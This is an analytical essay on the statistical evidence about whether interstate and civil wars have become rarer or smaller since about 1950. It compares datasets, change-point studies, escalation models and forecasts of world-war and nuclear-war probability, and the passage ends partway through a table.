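New wars became more common after the nineteenth century according to Correlates of War, but much rarer according to Project Mars. The two datasets include different wars, so the choice of divisor can't explain the difference. Project Mars is the better source for claims about the whole world.

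It leaves out purely guerrilla wars, so it can show a decline only in conventional war. It also starts in 1800, so it includes the Napoleonic Wars but not the French Revolutionary Wars or the Seven Years' War. Any starting date near a cluster of great wars will tilt the trend up or down.

The result also depends on which civil wars are added. The interstate list omits the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars, all of which began before 1950. Of the twenty deadliest wars in Project Mars but not in that list, half are from the nineteenth century and only three began after 1950, so including large civil wars strengthens the case for a decline. Including small ones weakens it, because the Uppsala programme, which counts conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year, has recorded more and more of them.

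### The wounded, the sick and civilians

Tanisha Fazal pointed out in *Dead Wrong?* (2014) that better medicine turns deaths into injuries. By her figures, armies in 1750 had fewer than two wounded for every soldier killed, and today they have more than six. Fazal and Poast write in *War Is Not Over* (2019) that the ratio stayed at about three to one for centuries and is now close to ten to one for the US military. They credit antibiotics, blood transfusion, body armour and helicopters that can get a wounded soldier to hospital within an hour. Their best projections halve the decline in war casualties.

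Better medicine can also keep whole wars out of the record. Correlates of War includes only wars with at least 1,000 deaths. If three people are wounded for every one killed, a war with 4,000 casualties has 1,000 deaths and is included. At ten to one, it has only about 360 deaths and is left out. Project Mars's lower threshold of 500 deaths reduces this problem but does not solve it.

Most recent wars have been civil wars, and rebels rarely have modern field hospitals, so medicine may explain less of the decline than Fazal and Poast think. They reply that state armies fight in civil wars too, and that aid organisations and foreign backers bring medicine and body armour to many rebels. But they admit that reliable counts of the wounded are scarce. Fazal concluded in 2014 that casualties had fallen even with the wounded included.

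Spagat and colleagues accept that medicine has saved many soldiers, but think this explains the decline in deaths. They compare it to the fall in deaths in childbirth, which is real even though doctors and hospitals caused it. This is a good reply if the question is how many people war kills, but it does not help show that governments have become more peaceful, since better surgery does not make a government less likely to attack. The medical gain might also disappear in a war between great powers. American helicopters could evacuate the wounded quickly in Iraq and Afghanistan because the United States controlled the skies, but neither side would control them in a war with China.

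Counting only battle deaths can also hide a decline, because it makes older wars look much less destructive than they were. Disease used to kill more soldiers than the enemy did, and this was true of American military personnel in every US war before the Second World War. In one six-week campaign of the Spanish–American War in 1898, fighting caused 293 casualties and illness 3,681. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed tens of millions of people in all, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 killed in action.

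Civilian deaths are harder to assess. A 1998 United Nations report put civilians at 5% of war deaths around 1900 and more than 90% in the 1990s. On those figures, 100,000 battle deaths would imply about 5,000 civilian deaths in the earlier period and 900,000 in the later one, and the fall in battle deaths would be almost meaningless. Pinker rejects the claim, relying on work by Adam Roberts, who found that civilians made up about 40% of the dead in Bosnia but at least three-quarters in the Iraq War that began in 2003. Mogensen notes that Roberts does not establish what the share was a century ago. The Taiping Rebellion suggests that enormous civilian losses are not new. Even Mary Kaldor, a leading proponent of the idea that most victims are now civilians, thinks war deaths of all kinds have probably fallen.

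The widest measure includes both murder and mass killing by governments. The charity evaluator GiveWell calculated that deaths in the world wars and under Stalin and Mao made life in the twentieth century as a whole more dangerous than homicide makes life in today's most murderous countries. By its estimate, those deaths cancelled out the benefit of the long fall in European homicide between the Middle Ages and the Enlightenment.

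### Violence before states

Pinker's series begins with people who lived outside states, and its data are weakest for them. He relied on collections of cases by the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley and the economist Samuel Bowles. Bowles gathered eight ethnographic and fifteen archaeological sources, and in both sets war accounted for about 14% of deaths on average. But he looked for sources that reported deaths from violence between groups, which probably over-represented more violent societies.

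The anthropologist Douglas Fry checked the ethnographic cases and found that all 46 "war" deaths among the Ache, who had one of the highest rates, were people whom Paraguayans had shot. Without the Ache and three other groups he considered unsuitable, the average fell to 7%. Brian Ferguson, another anthropologist, surveyed the archaeological record of Europe and the Near East and found that signs of war are rare in the earliest periods and become common only later. He accuses Pinker of cherry-picking sites with many casualties.

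Bowles replies that the societies in Fry's sample look peaceful because governments had suppressed fighting among them before anthropologists arrived. The two also define war differently. Fry counts an attack as war only if the attackers aim to kill members of another community more or less regardless of who they are, so a raid to kill one particular man is war for Bowles but not for Fry.

Larger samples suggest that violence rose and then fell. José María Gómez and colleagues (2016) estimated from almost 600 populations that other people caused about 2% of deaths in the Palaeolithic. The share was significantly higher in the Iron Age and the Middle Ages, and has since fallen well below 2%. In 2022 Halstead and Thomson reanalysed the same data for the period when farming began. About 1.7% of nearly 13,000 skeletons from foraging societies showed signs of a violent death, compared with 5.2%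 of nearly 12,000 from farming societies. These figures include murder, and many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. If the pattern is right, Pinker is correct that modern states are less violent than most earlier societies, but violence did not decline steadily, and some of the largest changes in how people live increased it.

### One in a thousand or one in four

Two calculations of how surprising the long peace is show how much a definition can matter. In *Better Angels*, Pinker used the rate of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945 to calculate the chance of at most one such war in the next 65 years, which saw only the Korean War. He got one in a thousand. Braumoeller used the record of the past five centuries to calculate the chance of seventy years without a "systemic" war, and got 24.3%. Both relied mainly on data that Jack Levy published in 1983, and Mogensen writes that he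 does not understand how the results could differ so much.

Mogensen rightly rules out the choice of formula, because Pinker's Poisson distribution and Braumoeller's binomial distribution give almost the same results for rare events. That leaves the yearly rate, which we can recover from each answer. In a Poisson process, if *m* is the number of wars we expect in a period, the probability of at most one is

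e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*).

This equals 0.001 when *m* is about 9.2, and 9.2 wars in 65 years is 0.14 wars a year. For Braumoeller, 0.98^70 is 24.3%, so his rate is 0.02 a year, and Pinker's is seven times as high.

Levy's data contain both rates. His full list, reprinted in Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3*, a chapter of a 1988 book, has 119 wars that involved at least one great power. Great powers fought on both sides in 64 of them. Leaving out the Korean War, the last of these, there were 63 between 1495 and 1945, or 0.14 a year. Elsewhere in the book, on a page that Braumoeller cites, Goldstein reports a much shorter list of ten "general wars" that Levy drew up in 1985. Eight of them came before 1900, which is about two a century, or 0.02 a year. Nye's *Old Wars Future Wars* also counts ten general wars and describes them as wars with a majority of the major powers and a high level of battle deaths.

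Pinker counted all wars between great powers, while Braumoeller counted only general wars. Pinker's 63 wars include both world wars, but also Arundel's Rebellion of 1549–50, in which France and England lost about 6,000 men. The slight differences in periods and outcomes hardly matter. At Braumoeller's rate, the probability of at most one general war in 65 years would be about 63%.

Pinker's figure depends on how he counts wars. Levy's list splits the Thirty Years' War into four wars, and treating it as one changes the odds from about one in 900 to one in 600. Fazal and Poast count Vietnam as a great-power war because Chinese forces took part. Counting two such wars since 1945 instead of one makes the odds about one in 170.

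The baseline matters much more. Of the 63 wars, 27 began by 1600, 17 in the seventeenth century, ten in the eighteenth, five in the nineteenth and four between 1901 and 1945. Pinker's average therefore mostly reflects an age when kings fought each other almost constantly. From 1816 to 1945 there were eight great-power wars in 130 years. At that rate, the chance of at most one such war is about 9% in 65 years and about 4% in the 81 years to 2026. Pinker did try starting from 1815 and reported a probability below 0.4%, but for a different class of wars, those that involved at least one great power.

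Braumoeller's best-known claim is that it would take about 150 years of peace to reject conclusively the idea that the risk of systemic war is unchanged. This follows from his rate of 2% a year, at which the probability of unbroken peace falls below the conventional 5% threshold only after 149 years, in about 2094. The wait depends on the rate. Braumoeller told Popular Science that the historical average was "one or two big wars per century", and at one per century the wait would be almost 300 years.

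Braumoeller's class of wars is closer to what people fear when they ask about a world war. But a world war also requires great powers to fight each other, so a fall in the number of great-power wars would normally make world wars rarer too, unless the remaining wars have become more likely to grow. That is a serious possibility, because Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, describes a steady decline in the frequency of great-power war alongside a steady increase in the severity of war.

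### Choosing a measure

Braumoeller says there is no arguing about which measure people should care about. Some want to know "how bad war is as a worldwide public health problem", while he wants to understand how states behave. But each question still has a right and a wrong measure.

| Question | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How likely is an average person to die in battle? | Battle deaths per head of world population |
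| How much harm does war do? | All deaths, including those of civilians and from disease, plus injuries |
| How badly does war damage the countries that fight? | Deaths per head of their combined population |
| Have governments become less willing to fight? | Uses of force per pair of states able to fight |
| How likely is another world war? | General wars per year, or great-power wars per year multiplied by the chance that one becomes general |

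Deaths per head are a poor guide for forecasting world war, although most of the famous graphs use them. The count of general wars fits the question best but includes only ten cases in five centuries. Counting all great-power wars gives about six times as many cases, but the forecaster must then estimate how often such a war spreads.

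## Whether war changed after 1945 or 1950

Ten general wars in five centuries are too few to show whether the odds of such a war have changed since 1945. Researchers have therefore used longer lists, mostly of smaller wars, to test whether wars after some date have been rarer or less deadly than we would expect if nothing had changed. Most of those who did not fix the date in advance have put it close to 1950. They disagree about what changed, and the evidence is limited for the largest wars.

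### A simple before-and-after test

The simplest test fixes a date and compares the wars on either side of it. Kristian Gleditsch's list of interstate and civil wars has 362 up to 1945 and 212 afterwards. The largest, the Second World War, caused 781 battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world, and none of the later wars came near that. If each later war had a one in 362 chance of growing so large, the probability that none of the 212 would do so is

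(361/362)^212 ≈ 0.56.

This is the p-value for the hypothesis that nothing changed. We can repeat the calculation for lower minimum sizes.

| Minimum size (battle deaths per 100,000 people) | Wars, 1816–1945 | Wars, 1946–2007 | Probability of so few later wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 781 (Second World War) | 1 | 0 | 56% |
| 499 (First World War) | 2 | 0 | 31% |
| 52 (American Civil War) | 3 | 0 | 17% |
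| 51 (Chinese Civil War, second phase) | 3 | 1 | 47% |

The p-value never falls below 5%. It jumps in the last row because the second phase of the Chinese Civil War falls just after the dividing line. At smaller sizes it drops below 20% and then climbs above 80%, as the wars in Korea, Vietnam, southern Sudan and between Iran and Iraq enter the count.

Moving the dividing line from 1945 to the end of 1950 changes the result. The list dates wars by the year they began, so the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War move to the earlier period, which then contains all eight of the largest wars. At about three new wars a year, roughly 377 wars fall before the new line and 197 after it. If later wars were as likely to reach this size as earlier ones (8 in 377), the chance that none of the 197 would be that large is about 1.5%. With the line at 1945, six of the eight fall before it and two after, and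 the same calculation gives a 32% chance of two or fewer.

According to Spagat and colleagues, an earlier study using this test found evidence of a fall after 1950 in deaths per 100,000 people, but not in raw death tolls. Leaving out civil wars weakens the evidence, probably because fewer wars remain to compare.

### Letting the data choose the date

A researcher who tries two dates and reports the better one has an advantage that an ordinary p-value does not take into account. Change-point analysis tries to avoid this by treating the date, and even the number of breaks, as unknown. A computer compares the possible ways of cutting the series into stretches and scores how badly each stretch fits a single unchanging distribution. Extra cuts always improve the fit, so the method also charges a penalty for each one. It keeps the set of cuts with the lowest value of

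misfit of stretch 1 + misfit of stretch 2 + … + penalty for the number of cuts.

The usual versions of change point analysis look for changes in the average or the spread, so they work poorly on data with heavy tails. A single world war can multiply the average of the years around it, and these versions then report a break even if the underlying process has not changed. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) compares proportions instead. For each of many war sizes, it measures the share of wars in a period that were smaller, giving the most weight to the largest sizes. The Second World War therefore counts as one war above a given size, regardless of how many people it killed.

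Fagan and colleagues first tested the available methods on simulated wars. In each of 1,000 trials, they generated 600 wars from a power law whose exponent changed once, halfway through. Some standard methods found fifty or more breaks. Two versions with different penalties did best, but both often found breaks in data that had none. On such data, one correctly found no breaks in about 55% of trials, while the other found three or more in about 64%. The researchers therefore relied mainly on breaks that both versions found.

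In the full Correlates of War data, which include civil and colonial wars, both versions found breaks in 1913 and 1946. Adjusting for world population gave candidate breaks in 1883, 1912, 1952, 1956 and 1994, but the two versions no longer fully agreed. In Gleditsch's list, the raw figures suggested breaks in 1912, 1936, 1946 and 1994, but none was confirmed by both versions. The adjusted figures firmly supported only 1994. The stretched scale that Cirillo and Taleb recommend, which accounts for the fact that a war can't kill more people than exist, made little difference in most cases.

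Estimates of when war changed are approximate. The summary of an earlier draft of *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) placed the changes in the 1830s, around 1910, around 1950 and in 1994. The summary of the published version gives only broad periods: the early to mid-nineteenth century, the early to mid-twentieth and the late twentieth. The 1994 break fits the idea that ethnic warfare declined after the Cold War, but the data end in 2007, before civil wars became more common again from 2011.

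Two breaks, around 1910 and 1950, suggest that the four decades between them were exceptionally violent, and that the world may since have returned to something like its earlier condition. This is less reassuring for a forecaster than a single break after 1945, because a process that became more violent around 1910 could do so again. There was one such change in about 160 years outside the violent period. If that rate were constant, there would be a 36% chance of another between 2027 and 2099. A single case is a very poor basis for a rate, but it shows that a real improvement in 1950 need not last until 2100.

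### Korea, Vietnam and the word "anti-war"

Nils Lid Hjort and Céline Cunen, statisticians at the University of Oslo, first dated the change to 1965. *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* (Røsjø, 2018) describes their study of the 51 largest wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Hjort suggested that the Vietnam War, which television brought into millions of homes, might have made it harder for the United States and its allies to start another war. Pinker, who had dated the long peace from 1945, welcomed the finding.

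The date then moved. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, analysed all 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data and found 1950 the most likely break. They modelled the whole range of sizes, where others had concentrated on the largest wars. In their model, the probability that a war causes no more than *z* battle deaths is

F(*z*) = [*x*^*θ* / (1 + *x*^*θ*)]^*α*, where *x* = (*z* − 1,000)/*μ*.

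Here *μ* sets the typical size of a war, *α* adjusts the shape among smaller wars, and *θ* determines how heavy the tail is. For very large wars, the chance of exceeding *z* falls roughly in proportion to *z*^−*θ*, which is a power law. The researchers fitted these values separately to the wars before and after each candidate date, and compared how well the dates explained the data. The wars after 1950 had a lower median size and a lighter tail.

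Using all 95 wars makes it easier to detect a change, but it also means that ordinary wars affect the estimated probability of the largest ones. If a border war now kills 3,000 soldiers where it once killed 10,000, the model may also give a world war a lower probability. That inference is sound only if the same formula describes both kinds of war.

Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, report that 1939 and 1965 are also likely dates for the change. Hjort told the University of Oslo's research magazine Apollon that earlier and later wars clearly differ, but that the break could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Nuclear weapons, the United Nations, the Korean War and the protests over Vietnam all fall within the range of plausible dates, so the date alone cannot show which of them, if any, explains the peace that followed.

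Cunen and Hjort tried to narrow the range with a second kind of evidence. At Pinker's suggestion, they looked at how often words about war appear in the millions of books that Google has scanned, and they tried "anti-war" first. The word hardly appears before 1914, so they used only the later years. Its frequency rose most clearly in 1962, although 1927 and 1971 were also plausible. They then scored every year by how well a change in that year fitted each source, and added the two scores. The combined estimate was 1965, whether they gave the word as much weight as the battle deaths or only a fifth as much.

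Combining the sources makes sense only if the change in vocabulary and the change in battle deaths reflect the same event, which Cunen and Hjort acknowledge is a strong assumption. American combat troops arrived in Vietnam in 1965, and people write "anti-war" more often during a war. The change in the word's use may therefore reflect the Vietnam War more than a shift towards peace.

### Rarer wars or smaller ones?

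Battle deaths can fall because wars become less frequent or because they become smaller. The Oslo result concerns size, as does a Bayesian test by van Weezel (2020) in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*. He tried every year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible break in Gleditsch's list. Suppose that *a* of the *k* wars before a given year reached some minimum size, as did *y* of the *n* later wars. His starting estimate of the proportion of wars that large was a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *k* − *a*, which has mean *a*/*k*. The later wars updated the parameters to *a* + *y* and *k* − *a* + *n* − *y*. His "probability of decline" is the chance that a random draw from the updated distribution is lower than one from the starting distribution.

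Van Weezel used 66% as the threshold for this probability above which he called a decline likely, following guidance written for climate scientists. For raw death tolls, the probability never exceeded 37% when averaged over all minimum sizes. For deaths as a share of world population, it passed 66% for a break in 1940, peaked for 1947, and stayed above 66% for later dates.

His method probably understates the evidence for a change, because the updated distribution still includes the earlier wars. Suppose 20 of 100 early wars were large, but only 10 of 100 later ones. The method would compare 20% with 15%, the share of all 200 wars that were large, and give a probability of decline of about 86%. Comparing the two periods directly would give about 98%. The raw average is also too low because one of the minimum sizes is 1,000 deaths. Every war on the list reaches that size, so it contributes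 a probability of zero whether or not war changed. Correcting these faults would raise his figures by an amount that varies with the size of war.

Project Mars data suggest that wars became rarer after 1950. The dataset lists 203 conventional wars from 1800 to 1950, or 1.34 a year. At that rate we would expect 82 in the following 61 years, but there were 49. Spagat and colleagues put the chance of so few at less than one in 10,000. The evidence is weaker (p = 0.07) if the comparison is only with 1900–1950, when wars began less often than in the nineteenth century.

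But the wars in Project Mars did not become smaller in absolute terms. Of the 49 wars after 1950, 28 (57%) killed more than 4,178 soldiers, the median for the whole list, compared with about 48% of the earlier wars. The Oslo researchers found the reverse in the interstate wars of the Correlates of War, where the typical war became smaller and new wars did not become rarer. The most likely explanation is that the nineteenth-century wars found only in Project Mars are mostly fairly small, which raises the earlier rate of war and lowers the earlier median. The two results therefore confirm each other less than their shared date suggests.

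Spagat and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, starting with a distribution of possible rates centred on the 1800–1950 average of 1.34 wars a year and updating it with the 49 later wars. A random draw from the updated distribution was lower than one from the starting distribution 91% of the time, or 79% when the starting distribution was centred on the 1900–1950 average of 1.04. Both figures are fairly low because the starting distribution includes some very low rates. The updated rates fall below the earlier average itself 99% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second. For wars with more than about 30,000 soldiers killed, the evidence is ambiguous and can even suggest an increase.

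In May 2026, Royal Holloway, Spagat's university, listed this work by Spagat and colleagues as an unpublished working paper from March 2023.

### What the agreement on 1950 is worth

Several studies point to a date near 1950, but they are far from independent because they share data and researchers. Nearly all use the Correlates of War, the list Gleditsch built from it, or both. Fagan and van Weezel had each published an analysis before they joined Spagat to study a new list, Project Mars. Their joint study is the best check on the others because it tested a date from earlier work on a new list, though that list contains most of the same large wars.

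The researchers also knew the history of the twentieth century before they chose their methods. A change-point method can account for the search over dates, but not for choices about whether to include civil wars, whether to divide by population, or which analysis to pursue further. Fagan and colleagues warn that looking for breaks to support a hypothesis creates a real danger of bias. They also warn that if scholars accept a break only when somebody can explain it, the literature will be biased the other way, towards studies that find none.

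Spagat and colleagues offer an explanation for a change in 1950. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that much of what we associate with the Cold War, including large American armies in Europe and the fear of limited wars, came only after war broke out in Korea. Each side in Korea tried to conquer the other's half and failed, with enormous losses. On this view, the superpowers learned to compete without trying to change the existing division of the world, although they also began an arms race.

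If people learned that lesson from the Korean War, the war belongs before the break. Someone who credits nuclear weapons or the United Nations with the change should draw the line at 1945 and count Korea as a large war that neither prevented. The choice determines whether the simple test of the eight largest wars gives 1.5% or 32%, so the statistical result depends heavily on the historical argument.

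War may also have changed gradually, without a sudden break. Pinker and Gat describe forces such as trade and wealth that grew over generations. A method that can detect only abrupt changes will usually represent a gradual decline as one or more steps, whose dates have no special meaning. Fagan and colleagues did not test for gradual change.

### The largest wars

The evidence for a change is weakest for the largest wars, which matter most to a forecast of world war. Project Mars lists three wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed before 1900, seven from 1900 to 1950, and four after 1950. That makes ten in the first 151 years and four in the next 61, or about one every 15 years in both periods. After 1950, such wars were about half as frequent as in 1900–1950 but twice as frequent as in the nineteenth century.

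This does not show that the rate stayed the same. With so few wars, a 95% confidence interval for the later rate runs from about a quarter of the earlier rate to more than three times it. A test also had little chance of detecting an improvement. At the old rate we would expect four such wars in 61 years, and the result would have been significant at the 2.5% level that Spagat and colleagues use only if there had been none. If the rate had halved, the chance of seeing none, and so of detecting the change, would have been only 13%.

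A fall in the rate of smaller wars is easier to detect. Spagat and colleagues calculate that 61 years of data are usually enough to detect a fall of 40% or 50%, even in the rate of wars well above the median size. A fall of 10% or 20% would probably go undetected even if the test included every conventional war.

Evidence also builds up gradually, although significance tests encourage people to treat it as all or nothing. In Gleditsch's list, the absence of any war after 1945 as large as the First World War has a p-value of 31%. If the next 212 wars were also all smaller than that, the p-value would fall to about 10%. The test would still not reject the hypothesis of no change, but there would be good reason to doubt that hypothesis.

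### Large wars since 2003

The wars since 2003 offer a fairer test than the older ones because they played no part in the choice of dates or methods. Clauset's data end with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. His rate up to 1939 is one interstate war with at least 26,625 battle deaths every 6.2 years, and his later rate is one every 12.8 years. For the 23 years from 2004 to 2026, the earlier rate implies 3.7 such wars and the later rate implies 1.8.

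Only one war between states, Russia's war in Ukraine, seems to have killed more than 26,625 people in battle. The war between Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2020, for example, killed about 7,000 soldiers. Counting civil wars would add those in Syria and in the Ethiopian region of Tigray, which both far exceeded 26,625 battle deaths. Foreign armies fought in both, but Cunen told Røsjø that the database treats Syria as an internal conflict that other states joined, and the same reasoning would exclude Tigray.

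The probability of exactly one large war in these 23 years is about 9% at the older, higher rate and 30% at the newer, lower one. The record since 2003 is therefore 3.3 times as likely if the lower rate has continued. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2003 should now give the lower one a probability of about 77%.

The years since 2003 also strengthen the comparison between the whole periods. Nineteen large wars began in the 117 years to 1939, and six have begun in the 87 years since. If those 25 wars had started at random times across the two centuries, the chance of six or fewer starting after 1939 would be about 4%. That probability was 10% in 2003, so by this measure the long peace has recently become statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

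That result is fragile. Counting Tigray as a war between states, because of Eritrea's part in it, would raise the 4% to 7.5% and lower the ratio from 3.3 to 1.6. The comparison also relies heavily on the ten large wars of 1914–1939. If we compare the years since 1939 only with 1823–1913, which had nine large wars, a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The updated count therefore supports the view that the era of the world wars was exceptional. It provides little evidence about whether the present is more peaceful than the nineteenth century, and even less about the odds of a world war.

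### What would settle the matter

For conventional wars of ordinary size, the question could be largely settled soon. Gleditsch's list, as these studies used it, ends in 2007, and Project Mars ends in 2011. If researchers extended both to the present under the existing rules, they could test for a break at 1950, chosen in advance, using 15 to 19 years of new data. Spagat and colleagues have already calculated that, for the largest quarter of wars by raw death toll, four or more new wars between 2012 and 2031 would prevent a statistically significant result. The war in Ukraine is one, and the war in Tigray is probably another.

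A change in the rate of large wars between states will take much longer to confirm. The record now favours Clauset's lower rate over the older one by 3.3 to one. If the lower rate is the true one, that ratio would take nearly 70 more years, on average, to reach 20 to one. That would be about 2095, too late to help forecast the rest of this century.

Researchers could learn faster by studying how small conflicts escalate into wars. The Peace Research Institute Oslo uses a database of every conflict since 1946 that killed more than 25 people in a year, and Apollon reports that the institute's researchers are developing ways to identify when a dispute is turning into a war. Small clashes are common enough that researchers could tell within a decade or two whether they have become less likely to escalate. Clashes between nuclear powers would be the most useful cases, but they are much rarer,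 and restraint in a border skirmish may not carry over to a war that one side believes it is losing.

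## How likely the worst outcomes are

Whatever changed after 1945, a forecaster still needs to estimate the probability of a war at least as large as the world wars. Braumoeller told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the problem is like drawing from a deck of 96 cards, each representing a past war. The most common cards are wars with about 1,000 battle deaths, but one card is the First World War and another is the Second.

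At the average rate since 1823, about 52 wars between states start in a century. If the size of each were drawn at random from the wars on record, the chance of at least one as large as the Second World War would be about 42%. This method gives a larger war no chance, because none is on record. Researchers therefore estimate the chance of larger wars by fitting a formula to the large wars on record and extending it.

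### Extending the record

Clauset uses Richardson's model, in which the odds of wars of every size stay constant over time, to estimate a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million). This is almost the same as the estimate from the deck. If the rate stays constant, the chance of such a war from 2027 to 2099 is about 34%.

A rough version of the calculation shows what the figure depends on. Of Clauset's 95 wars, 51 had at least 7,061 battle deaths. If *α* is the exponent of the power law, the chance that a war of that size reaches at least *S* deaths is

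(*S*/7,061)^−(*α* − 1).

With Clauset's exponent of 1.53, about 1.6% of these wars, or 0.9% of all wars, should be as large as the Second World War. The chance of at least one war that large in 52 wars is then 37%. Clauset's published figure is somewhat higher, probably because he averaged over many fits to resampled records. The exponent has a standard error of 0.07, and the table shows the results for exponents one standard error higher and lower.

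| Chance per century of a war with at least this many battle deaths | Exponent 1.46 | Exponent 1.53 | Exponent 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 55% | 37% | 23% |
| 83 million (1% of humanity today) | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| 415 million (5% of humanity today) | 16% | 8% | 4% |

All three exponents are compatible with the data. Depending on which is used, the estimate in the first row changes by a factor of a little over two and the estimate in the last row by a factor of about four, so the estimates are less reliable for larger wars. For the very largest wars, they become absurd. With an exponent of 1.53 and no upper limit, the formula gives a 1.7% chance per century of a war with more battle deaths than there are people alive.

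Braumoeller made similar estimates in *Only the Dead*, in passages that Mogensen quotes. He estimated that the next war has about a one in 350 chance of killing more than 1% of the world's population in battle. If there are fifty wars per century, the chance of at least one that large is about 13%, and the chance of at least one that kills more than 5% is just over 5%. He based these figures on wars since 1945, none of which killed much more than 0.05%, so even the 1% threshold is about twenty times the toll of any war in those data. The Second World War killed about 0.8% in battle.

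Braumoeller seems to have applied one of his better-known figures to the wrong size of war. He gives a war a one in 200 chance of causing almost twice the battle deaths of the Second World War, then puts the chance of "such a war" in the next century at nearly 40%. But over fifty wars, a one in 200 chance per war comes to only 22%. The 40% fits the 1% chance he gives of a war being as deadly as the First World War.

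The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they mostly draw on the same list of wars and assume that its pattern continues. If large wars keep starting only as often as they did between 1940 and 2003, and remain as likely as ever to become enormous, Clauset's 43% estimate falls to about 28%.

### How wars grow

A fitted tail describes how large wars have been, but not how they became that large. A war could become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time, or escalates. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. The length of a war explained little of its size. For example, the war between Ethiopia's government and the Oromo Liberation Front had killed about 650 people in 25 years by 2008, while the Chinese Civil War killed more than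 a million in four years.

Their model multiplies each year's deaths by a random factor to get the next year's:

deaths next year = *λ* × deaths this year.

Suppose a war kills 20,000 people in its first year. If the yearly death toll is then multiplied by *λ* values of 2, 1 and 10, the next three years bring 40,000, 40,000 and 400,000 deaths. The war kills 500,000 people in total, four-fifths of them in its last year, although it began no more violently than many wars that stayed small.

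Recorded intensity did not change from one year to the next (*λ* = 1) 44% of the time, partly because the compilers often had only a total for several years and divided it evenly. In the remaining cases, rises and falls of a given size were about equally common. In each further year of fighting, a conflict had roughly a 10% chance of doubling in intensity and a 1% chance of growing at least tenfold. These findings fit poorly with theories that treat war as a kind of bargaining, in which fighting should tend to die down as both sides learn which is stronger.

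Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less intense, but large wars between states did not. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a civil war can draw on only one country's population, and that rebels find it harder than governments to raise more troops and money. States can tax and conscript, and their allies can join in. Foreign support for rebels may weaken these limits on civil wars, as it perhaps did in Afghanistan in the 1980s.

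To test the model on civil wars, the researchers drew each simulated war's length, first-year deaths and yearly escalation factors from the historical data. The simulated wars closely matched the real ones in size. This is a strong result because the model has no adjustable numbers that could be tuned to improve the fit. When the researchers removed escalation and multiplied first-year deaths by length, they got too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

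The evidence on wars between states is weaker. It covers only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars, so a moderate tendency for wars to calm down could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also lacked first-year deaths for most of the wars they wanted to explain, so they used the civil-war figures multiplied by 20. One random factor a year then produced slightly too few of the very largest wars, while two gave a close match. Escalation can therefore account for the sizes of past wars, but other processes might too.

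Braumoeller described one such process in the podcast interview. Two players start in the middle of a football field and toss a coin to decide which way to move. Each burns a dollar at every toss. Most games end quickly at one goal line or the other, but a few go on almost indefinitely and become ruinously expensive. He compared these long games to the trench warfare of the First World War. Every toss costs the same, so in this model the largest wars are the longest stalemates. That fits the First World War better than wars in general, because a war's length is only weakly related to its death toll.

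The escalation model produces very wide forecasts for individual wars. For a hypothetical civil war in China or India, the most likely toll is about 50,000 battle deaths, and for one in the United States or Nigeria it is about 10,000. In all four countries, most of the probability is spread between 1,000 and a million deaths. A government that enters a war expecting a few thousand deaths may be right about the typical outcome and still be taking a serious risk of catastrophe. On this model, an enormous war between states is also no less likely to grow tenfold than a small one.

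### Nuclear weapons and the tail

Almost all the deaths in the data used to fit the tail come from wars in which armies took years to kill millions of people, whereas nuclear weapons could kill as many in a day. The fitted tail remains reliable only if nuclear weapons have not changed how often large wars grow even larger.

Changes in how armies fight have probably altered the chance of very large wars before. Braumoeller cites research by Lars-Erik Cederman, who helped develop the escalation model, which found that wars among major powers became more prone to grow after the Napoleonic era. Cederman attributes this to mass armies, and some historians attribute it to railways. Braumoeller looked for another change in the two centuries since and found none. But the Correlates of War list has only one war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan,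 so it provides almost no evidence about how such wars grow.

Nuclear weapons could make large wars rarer but the deadliest ones more likely. Suppose deterrence has halved the frequency of wars as large as the Second World War, but a third of those that still happen turn nuclear and kill a billion people each. The chance per century of a war at least as large as the Second World War would fall from 43% to about 25%. The chance of a billion deaths would rise from 5% under Clauset's original formula to about 9%, even though the record would look like steady improvement for many decades.

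A distribution fitted to battle deaths also leaves out most of the people a nuclear war would kill, because they would be civilians. An upper limit on deaths, like the one Cirillo and Taleb use, rules out impossibly large wars but doesn't show how nuclear weapons have changed the odds of possible ones. Fitted tails are therefore reasonable evidence about wars up to roughly the size of the Second World War. For larger wars, they mainly show that the probability shouldn't be treated as negligible just because none is on record.

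### Events that have never happened

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A forecaster who put the yearly probability of nuclear war at zero because it has happened in none of the past 80 years would clearly be overconfident. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for such cases, known as the rule of succession. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* years, its probability next year is

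(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

With *s* = 0 and *n* = 80, the rule gives 1/82, or about 1.2%. It assumes that the yearly probability is fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely before we look at the record. A long run without the event makes the high values implausible. If we average over the values that remain, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 73 years is 73/154, or about 47%.

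That starting assumption is hard to defend because it gives nuclear war an average probability of 50% in the first year, and makes a yearly risk above 90% as likely as one below 10%. Other starting assumptions produce very different answers from the same 80 years. The second and third rows of the table use distributions that favour low values.

| Starting assumption about the yearly probability | Next year | Next 73 years |
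|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely (Laplace) | 1.2% | 47% |
| Low values more likely, with an average of 1% | 0.6% | 29% |
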